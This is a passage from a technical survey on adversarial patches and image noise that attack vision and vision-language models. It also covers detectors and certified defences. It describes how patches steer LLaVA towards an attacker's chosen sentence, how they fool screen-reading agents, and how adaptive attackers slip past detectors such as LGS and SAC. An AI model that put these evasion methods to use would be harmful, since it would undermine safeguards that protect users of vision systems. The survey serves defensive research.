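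IAP isn't fully unbounded either. It multiplies a pixel's three colour values by the same factor, so the attacker can choose only one number per pixel instead of three, at least until a value reaches 1. A black pixel can't change at all, because its values are zero. The results are better read as evidence that a uniform cap is an inefficient way to hide an attack, because it allows as much noise on a smooth surface, where people will see it, as in fur, where they won't.

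### Patches that look like ordinary pictures

An attacker can also leave the patch visible but make it look harmless. In *Spatial-Spectral Homogeneous Attacks on Physical-World Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), Liu, Chen and Hu start from a picture of something familiar, such as a dog, and change its pixels by at most 16/255. The attacker sees only the model's text answers and may use up to 10,000 queries.

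The objective pushes the model towards the attacker's sentence and also rewards a patch that resembles its surroundings. One part compares the patch's pixel values with those of up to eight neighbouring areas of the same size. Another splits the image into coarse and fine patterns, as JPEG does, and favours a patch whose mix of patterns is similar to that of the rest of the photograph. The search also varies the lighting, rotates the patch by up to 30 degrees, resizes it by up to 15% and bends it slightly to prepare it for printing.

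LLaVA-1.5 gave the attacker's target answer, exactly "I don't know", 87.5% of the time on digital MS-COCO photographs. Liu and colleagues then put printed patches in real scenes and took 100 photographs, and the rate fell to 75.7%. When the target was a longer, threatening sentence, the rate was 82.9% on the digital photographs and 71.3% on the photographs of real scenes.

Making the patch look natural barely lowered the attack's success rate in these tests. A patch that started as an image of a dog succeeded 87.5% of the time and one that started as a cat 86.8%, compared with 88.2% for one that started as random noise.

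Patch size had little effect on success. The rate was 80.7% with a patch 32 pixels wide and 86.9% with one 256 pixels wide, which has 64 times the area. In a 336 by 336 image, the smaller patch would cover less than 1%. Bailey and colleagues had no successes with a patch covering 3% of the image, even though they had the model's gradients and could choose the pixels freely. Their patch had to work for any instruction and their model was different, so the two results don't directly conflict. But it is unusual for a much weaker attacker to do so much better, so the higher success rates need independent replication.

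Liu and colleagues describe the printed patches as imperceptible but support this only with example pictures. The budget limits changes to the dog picture, not to the scene. People would therefore see a dog, though they might have no reason to suspect it. SSIM and LPIPS compare the image with the original, so they can't measure this disguise, because a harmless-looking dog and a square of coloured noise both replace part of the scene. A better test would show people the scene once and ask whether anything looks out of place.

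### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

To compare two attacks fairly, researchers have to keep the model, goal, area, budget, position and access the same. Changing any one of these can reverse the result or create a difference where there was none.

Changing only the model can make the gap between two attacks appear or disappear. IAP beat masked PGD by less than one percentage point on Swin Transformer Tiny but by 29 points on Swin Transformer Base, a larger version of the same design.

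The attacker's goal can matter even more. Bailey and colleagues also trained full-image noise to make LLaVA answer questions as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome. Noise of 4/255 produced the fixed sentence 94% of the time but never achieved this second goal. Success rose to 10% at 16/255, 40% at 32/255 and 70% at 64/255, though these rates come from only 20 test questions. Similarly, IAP's success rates of 89% to 97% without access to the target's gradients count any wrong label as a success, so they aren't comparable with its rates for "toaster".

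Stated budgets need checking against the results. Ai and colleagues say they used 16/255 for most experiments but 8/255 when comparing HardPatch with other attacks. But all six of HardPatch's scores in that comparison are exactly the averages of its scores in the main results. Either the main results also used 8/255, or HardPatch had twice the stated budget in the comparison.

An attack that chooses where to put its patch has an advantage over one that doesn't, so a comparison should give both the same region or let both choose. Dutta and Zhang don't say where they put the masked PGD patches. If those patches were on smoother areas than IAP's, part of the difference in visibility comes from the placement.

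Two attackers have equal access if they have the same information about the model and do a similar amount of searching. Bailey and colleagues' images for LLaVA never worked on another model, BLIP-2, so a white-box success rate can't replace a black-box one. Both attacks should also have to work on the same number of host images.

Finally, the researchers have to count successes the same way. *InfraPatch* (2026) does this for ten vision-language models adapted to infrared images, using a grey patch that always covers 5% of the image. It checks what each model answered before the attack and reports how many images each success rate is based on. For OpenFlamingo, the attack succeeded on 283 of 299 images.

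Researchers can match noise and patches on success and compare how visible they are, or match them on visibility and compare success, because the two can't have both the same area and the same budget. In Bailey and colleagues' test with the fixed sentence, noise of 4/255 and a patch over 7% of the image both succeeded about 95% of the time. The noise is much harder to see, but an attacker needs control of the whole image to use it.

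## Which detectors and defences work against which form?

Most defences against patches search the image for one region that stands out, then remove it. They work best against bold replacement patches, less well against faint overlays, and poorly against full-image noise, which has no single region to remove. Compressing or denoising the whole image tends to work best against full-image noise and worst against bold patches. Certified defences don't need to find the patch, but each one covers only patches up to a stated size.

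### What the detectors look for

A patch has to outweigh the rest of the image, which usually leaves measurable traces. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 patch defences, including LGS, Jedi and Zmask. SentiNet and Jujutsu protect image classifiers, and Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman (2023) tested both in *Jujutsu*.

| Trace | How a detector measures it | Example |
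|---|---|---|
| Concentrated saliency | Uses gradients to find the pixels that affect the prediction most | SentiNet, Jujutsu |
| High local entropy | Measures how varied the pixel values are | Jedi |
| Sharp local variation | Compares neighbouring pixels | LGS |
| Image residual | Subtracts a denoised copy from the image | Arvinte and colleagues |
| Extreme internal values | Looks for unusually large values inside the network | Zmask |
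| Changed prediction | Covers or repaints a region and classifies the image again | Jujutsu |

Entropy is usually defined as −Σ p·log₂ p, where p is the share of pixels with a given value. It ranges from 0 bits, when all pixels in a window have the same value, to 8 bits, when all 256 values are equally common. A patch of jumbled colours has an entropy near 8 bits. On a flat grey wall, noise from FGSM, the one-step gradient attack, produces only two values, so the entropy is at most 1 bit.

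A simple denoiser might replace each pixel with the average of itself and its two neighbours. In a row of pixels that are all 0.5, the residual is then zero everywhere. If a patch changes two adjacent pixels to 0 and 1, the average at each is still 0.5, so their residuals are −0.5 and 0.5. If an overlay instead shifts the two pixels by 8/255 in opposite directions, their residuals are only about 0.03 in size, and the grain of an ordinary photograph can leave residuals that large.

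### Locating and repairing a patch

Jujutsu handles a suspect image in seven steps:

1. Compute how strongly each pixel affects the network's current answer, averaging the gradients over 50 noisy copies of the image.
2. Replace each value in this map with the average of the 51 by 51 square around it. A single influential pixel then counts for little, while a dense patch still stands out.
3. Draw a box around the highest point, covering about 20% of the image.
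4. Paste the contents of the box into two clean images, in the places that matter least to the network's answer.
5. Flag the suspect image if both of the other images now get the same label as it does.
6. Blank out some or all of the pixels in the box, let a generative network repaint them from their surroundings, and classify the result.
7. If the label is still the same, treat the detection as a false alarm.

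The transplant in steps 4 and 5 distinguishes patches from ordinary objects. A patch trained to produce the label "toaster" on any photograph will usually do so on the new images too, but a dog's ear pasted into the corner of a kitchen photograph rarely changes the label to "dog". SentiNet pastes suspicious regions at random positions, so a harmless region may cover the new image's main object and cause a false alarm.

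Chen and colleagues tested square patches covering 5% to 7% of the image on four datasets. By step 5, Jujutsu had caught 95.93% of the attacked images and wrongly flagged 3.33% of the clean ones. When the whole box was repainted, steps 6 and 7 reduced false alarms to 0.71% and barely changed the detection rate, which was 95.86%. The hardest case was a 5% patch on photographs of faces, where step 5 caught 69.09%.

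Even a false-alarm rate of 0.71% may be too high for some uses. If one image in 10,000 contains a patch, the defence will raise more than 70 false alarms for every patch it detects.

After repair, the network gave the correct label for 79.73% of attacked images on average. Repainting helped most on faces, where the rate was 64.56%, compared with 48.12% when the box was blanked out. On ImageNet, the rate was 77.47% with repainting and 75.24% with blanking. The repainting rate on ImageNet is higher than the network's ordinary accuracy of 74.17%, probably because the test included only images the network had originally classified correctly.

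SentiNet detected 73.04% of the same ImageNet attacks with a false-alarm rate of 7.66%, while Jujutsu detected 96.89% with a rate of 1.74%. LGS, which smooths regions with sharp local variation, recovered the correct label for 53.86% of them.

The transplant test only detects patches that work on other images, so the single-photograph patches in *LaVAN* would probably evade it. Chen and colleagues also had very limited success against untargeted attacks.

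*Defending Adversarial Patches via Joint Region Localizing and Inpainting* (Chen and Wei, 2023) describes a related defence that is trained to locate and repaint the patch together. One branch of the network finds edges that don't fit their surroundings, and another finds extreme internal values. A third part repaints the region, and its training rewards both realistic pixels and normal values inside the classifier. On traffic signs, the paper reports a figure of 57%, against 37% for earlier defences, but it describes the 57% both as a gain in accuracy and as the share of images recovered, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

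### Why faint changes are harder to detect

Arvinte and colleagues trained a small network on residuals from 32 by 32 photographs. They tested it on changes confined to a rectangle, ranging from a budget of 8/255 to unrestricted replacement. For comparison, they tested a check that flags an image whenever the classifier isn't confident. The table shows how many clean images each method flags when it is set to catch 95% of successful attacks.

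| Largest change inside the rectangle | False alarms, residual detector | False alarms, confidence check |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 25.75% | 29.72% |
| 16/255 | 6.67% | 43.60% |
| 64/255 | 0.03% | 81.52% |
| Unrestricted | 0.00% | 93.40% |

The two methods have opposite weaknesses. Checking the residual can catch bold patches because they leave large residuals, but checking the top class's lead can miss them because they make the classifier confident in its wrong answer. In later tests, Arvinte and colleagues combined the methods, accepting an image only if its residual looked normal and the top class led the next by at least 3 points.

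They also point out that faint changes fooled their classifier less often, so there were fewer successful attacks to miss. But in Dutta and Zhang's tests, faint masked overlays fooled some networks nearly every time. Dutta and Zhang's IAP patch, which follows the texture of the photograph, would probably leave weak residuals too.

Arvinte and colleagues trained the detector to accept random noise of up to 3/255, so that it wouldn't flag ordinary noisy images. In Aichberger and colleagues' attack on screen-reading agents, the changes to the wallpaper had an average limit of about the same size. A detector like this one couldn't distinguish those changes from noise by size alone, so it would have to recognise their pattern.

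Locate-and-repair methods are poorly suited to full-image noise, even when the noise is strong. Because the noise covers the whole picture, they have no clean surroundings to compare a region with or repaint it from. The box that Jujutsu copies to another image would contain only about a fifth of the noise, and repainting that box in the original would leave the rest in place.

### When the attacker knows about the detector

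An attacker who knows how a detector works can search for a patch that fools both the classifier and the detector. The combined detector of Arvinte and colleagues was 98.55% accurate against unrestricted patches designed without taking it into account. When the attacker knew every detail, patches at random positions got past both networks 32.05% of the time. For 87.8% of the images, the patch worked in at least one of the 40 positions tried.

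Choosing where to place the patch helped even an attacker who only suspected that a detector existed. At the default setting, the detector caught the patch in every tested position for just 8% of images. A stricter setting protected about half the images but raised the false alarm rate to 17%.

Jujutsu did better in its designers' tests. Chen and colleagues trained patches to keep their saliency low, and the patches' average success rate fell from 99% to 4.9%. A patch needs a large influence on the answer, and the saliency map measures that influence. However, the attack was so slow that the team cut the number of noisy copies per gradient from 50 to 5 and trained on only 200 images. An attacker with more computing power might do better.

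Patches trained to survive having half their pixels blanked out succeeded 48% of the time on average when Jujutsu repainted half the box, and 22% when it repainted the whole box.

Zheng and colleagues found that some defences resisted attackers who adapted to them much better than others. Attackers can defeat LGS by making the patch smoother. Jedi and Zmask were harder to defeat because lowering a patch's entropy or its effect on the model's internal values also weakens the attack. SAC, which trains a network to outline patches, was easy to bypass.

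PAD and DIFFender also resisted attacks fairly well, because attackers have trouble computing useful gradients through PAD's large general-purpose segmentation model and DIFFender's random process. A better search method could remove that protection.

### Patches that look natural

For their main comparison, Zheng and colleagues used 94 patches that hide people from 11 object detectors. Without a defence, average precision was 30.74. NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard each raised it to about 76. PAD took about 30 seconds per image, too slow for a moving car, and in tests with printed patches it sometimes misidentified people as patches.

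Locating a patch accurately doesn't guarantee that the model will then give the right answer. NAPGuard located patches best, but NutNet left the fewest successful attacks. A mask may disable a patch even if it misses the edge, but it can cause a new mistake if it covers part of a person.

Patches that resemble ordinary pictures were harder to defend against. Against GNAP, one such attack, SAC left average precision unchanged at about 73, and PAD raised it to 83. Against the more artificial T-SEA patches, PAD raised it from 37 to 74. The gains against GNAP were smaller partly because those patches had lowered precision less.

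Zheng and colleagues argue that trained detectors fail on natural-looking patches because these are unlike the patches in their training data. They found little difference in fine detail between natural-looking patches and others, although earlier researchers had thought that fine detail helped natural-looking patches blend in. Retraining on more varied patches supports the training-data explanation, since it raised the average precision with SAC from 4.17 to 71.29 against AdvCloak, an attack left out of the new training set. With another defence, Adyolo, the same retraining raised average precision against AdvCloak only from 18.29 to 22.36.

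### Compression and purification

JPEG compression rounds away weak, fine patterns, so it removes much faint noise but not a bold patch. With the rounding step of 40 from the earlier example, a patch that raises a pattern's strength to 200 survives intact.

Purification uses a trained model to redraw the image without the perturbation. Suppose it adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every pixel, then removes the noise with a network trained on ordinary photographs. An adversarial change of 8/255, or 0.03, is less than a third of that standard deviation, so much of it is lost when the network redraws the fine detail. A patch pixel that differs from the host image by 0.5 differs by five times the standard deviation, so the network keeps the patch's shapes and colours, as it does those of real objects.

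Zheng and colleagues also say that denoising and rescaling work less well against patches, because patches can change pixels without limit. Bailey and colleagues' preliminary test of random noise and JPEG compression is consistent with this.

A generative model can still help against patches if it first finds the region to redraw. DIFFender and NutNet both use one, but of the nine uncertified defences in the main comparison, DIFFender had the lowest average precision and NutNet had the highest. The type of model therefore matters less than how well the defence uses it.

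### Does training against one form help against another?

Adversarial training against noise of up to 8/255 teaches a network to resist small changes anywhere in the image, including faint overlays in one region. A patch can change a pixel value by up to 1, far more than that limit. Training against patches leaves out attacks that change pixels outside the patch. Either kind of training may also help a network resist attacks it wasn't trained on, but there is little reason to expect this.

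Training against one patch doesn't fully carry over to another. Chen and colleagues trained networks on ImageNette against patches that covered 7% of the image. Accuracy under attack was 92.29% when the patches targeted one class and 78.97% when they targeted five. Mistakes on clean images rose from 20.23% to 27.05%. The tests used only patches, so they don't measure any benefit against noise.

Detectors may transfer better than classifiers to forms of perturbation they weren't trained on. Arvinte and colleagues trained their residual detector on overlays of 8/255 and 16/255, and it caught unrestricted patches even more reliably. But a bold patch leaves a stronger trace of the kind the detector was trained to find, whereas it pushes a classifier further towards the wrong answer. *PBCAT*, the training method for object detectors, uses full-image and regional perturbations together, so it doesn't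 rely on transfer.

### Hiding every possible patch

PatchCleanser, a certified defence from 2022, covers parts of the image with blank squares (masks) so that at least one hides any patch of a given size. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied it to road-sign pictures of 32 by 32 pixels and patches 5 pixels wide. It used 36 masks in a 6 by 6 grid, each 9 pixels wide and starting 5 pixels after the previous one.

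A mask must be p + s − 1 columns wide, where p is the width of the patch and s is the distance from the start of one mask to the start of the next. Here, that is 5 + 5 − 1 = 9. For example, a patch over columns 13 to 17 fits inside the mask over columns 10 to 18. The same holds for rows, so one of the 36 masks always hides the whole patch.

The defence classifies the 36 masked copies. If they all get the same label, it returns that label. Otherwise, it adds each mask in turn as a second mask to every copy whose label differs from the majority label. If one of these copies keeps its label under every second mask, the defence returns that label. If none does, it returns the majority label.

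This procedure is certain to return the right label if the clean image gets that label under every single mask and every pair of masks. Suppose an attacker adds a patch to such an image:

- One mask hides the patch completely, so that copy is identical to a masked clean image and gets the right label. If all 36 copies agree, they must therefore agree on the right label.
- If the right label is in the minority, the copy with the hidden patch keeps it whatever second mask the defence adds, so the defence returns it.
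- A copy with a wrong label can't pass the same test, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the right label. If the right label is in the majority, the defence therefore falls back on it.

The proof doesn't depend on what the patch shows or how the attacker made it. Checking an image requires 666 classifications, one for each of the 36 single masks and 630 pairs of masks. Certified accuracy is the share of clean test images that get the right label in all 666.

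With ordinary training, Saxena and colleagues could certify only 1.7% of signs on a small network and 4.8% on ResNet-50. On the small network, they could certify none of the 651 speed-limit signs. A mask over the centre often hides the digits, and a 30 sign then looks the same as an 80 sign. Training on signs covered by pairs of these masks raised certified accuracy to 53.5% on the small network and 60.0% on ResNet-50. It also lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on clean signs by 2.4 percentage points with the defence running.

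### From quadratic to linear

With n masks, PatchCleanser needs n(n + 1)/2 classifications to check an image. *CertMask* (AAAI 2026) needs only n. It places the masks so that each possible patch is hidden by at least k of them, then classifies each masked copy once. If every copy gets the same label, it returns that label. If the labels differ and one appears exactly k times, it returns that one. Otherwise, it returns the majority label.

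With 196 masks, applying them singly requires 196 classifications instead of the 19,306 required for pairs. But the main experiments used k = 6, which takes many more masks. By the paper's formula, a 32-pixel patch and 48-pixel masks in a 224 by 224 image require 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks. Classifying the image once per mask therefore takes more classifications than the 666 PatchCleanser needs with 36 larger masks.

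The voting rule is a bigger concern because it can pick the wrong label. Suppose there are 12 masks and k is 2. Two masks hide the patch completely, and a third hides enough of it to restore the right label. The right label then appears three times and the attacker's label nine times. No label appears exactly twice, so the defence returns the attacker's label. The four theorems in *CertMask* cover where to put the masks but don't prove that the vote is always right. The paper's certified accuracies need independent checking before anyone relies on them as guarantees.

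### Current certified accuracies

The table below gives results on ImageNet for vision transformers. The first two rows come from *CertMask*. The others come from *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which also presents a new defence of that name. A dash means the source gives no figure for that size.

| Defence | Accuracy without a patch | Certified, 0.5% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch |
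|---|---|---|---|---|
| CertMask | 84.5% | – | 75.5% | 74.0% |
| PatchCleanser | 83.9% | – | 62.1% | 59.0% |
| PatchCURE | 81.4% | 63.5% | 53.4% | – |
| MRCert | 81.3% | 57.8% | 39.5% | – |
| VOT-CrossCert | 71.4% | 50.9% | 41.2% | – |

Excluding CertMask, the best of these defences guarantees the right answer on about three in five photographs when a patch covers 2% to 3% of the image. PatchCURE is a faster successor to PatchCleanser. VOT-CrossCert belongs to a different family of defences, which combine predictions from small parts of the image and lose about ten percentage points of accuracy on unattacked images.

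These percentages come from clean test images, but in deployment nobody knows in advance whether an input is clean. Zhou and colleagues proved that the usual masking check can never certify an image whose patch is already fooling the classifier. The check requires all predictions to agree, but the classifier mislabels the unmasked image and correctly labels the copy with the patch hidden. PatchCleanser may still return the right answer for such an image, but it can't certify it.

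MRCert tries to solve this by using up to four masks at once. On images with a real 16-pixel patch that fooled the classifier, it gave the right answer with a certificate 35.1% of the time, while PatchCURE could not do so for any of them. PatchCURE still gave more right answers overall on the patched test set, 67.6% against MRCert's 62.4%. Certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with MRCert took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds each.

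For object detectors, certified defences currently perform worse against known attacks than uncertified ones. When Zheng and colleagues put one T-SEA patch in each scene, YOLOv3's average precision was 32.20 without a defence, about 69 with the certified defences DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, and 87.42 with NutNet, which offers no guarantee.

### What each guarantee covers

What a guarantee covers follows from the reachable sets described earlier. The table adds the conditions on mask size, budget and opacity.

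| Attack | Guarantee against any content in a region | Guarantee against noise up to ε |
|---|---|---|
| Patch replacement | Yes, if one mask can hide the patch | No |
| Masked additive overlay | Yes, if one mask can hide the region | Yes, if its budget is at most ε |
| Blended overlay | Yes, if one mask can hide the region | Yes, if its opacity is at most ε |
| Full-image noise | No | Yes, up to ε |

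The entry for blended overlays follows from the formula, because a tint of opacity α can change a pixel value by at most α. A guarantee for 8/255 therefore covers tints of up to 3.1% opacity. The robust accuracies on RobustBench are upper limits, so they don't provide this kind of guarantee.

A patch guarantee depends more on the patch's height and width than on its area. *CertMask* notes that its masks can hide a patch of any shape that fits within the stated height and width. The thin X in Hu and colleagues' attack has a small area, but only a mask over the whole image could hide it. A guarantee against one small patch also doesn't cover a lens film with ten separate spots. Zhou and colleagues report that neither PatchCURE nor VOT-CrossCert could certify any image against two patches 48 pixels wide.

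### One-seventh of a screen

The guarantees from certified patch defences would also apply to a faint overlay if it were confined to a small enough region. Aichberger and colleagues' attack on screen-reading agents altered about one-seventh of the screen, which is about four to five times the area of the largest certified patch in the ImageNet table (3% of the image).

Larger masks would hide much more of the picture. A square covering one-seventh of a 224 by 224 image is 85 pixels wide. To cover it, a 6 by 6 grid would need masks 108 pixels wide, each hiding 23% of the image. Two masks could hide 46%, and the model would have to give the right answer wherever they fell.

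*CertMask* reports 66.8% certified accuracy for patches up to 130 pixels wide, which cover a third of the image. But it also reports about 62% for masks 120 pixels wide and says accuracy falls as masks grow. These results are hard to reconcile, because a 130-pixel patch needs a mask at least that wide.

Agents raise a further problem because they don't choose from a fixed list of labels. If a mask hides the button that the agent should click, the right action may change even without an attack. Comparing the outputs would also be slow, since 666 model calls at two seconds each would take 22 minutes per screenshot.

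When the attacker controls only a picture in a web page, a simpler defence would be to blank out that picture before taking the screenshot, so that its pixels couldn't affect the agent. The browser could do this because it has the picture's exact position. This would take one model call and work for a picture of any size, but the agent couldn't use the picture for its task.
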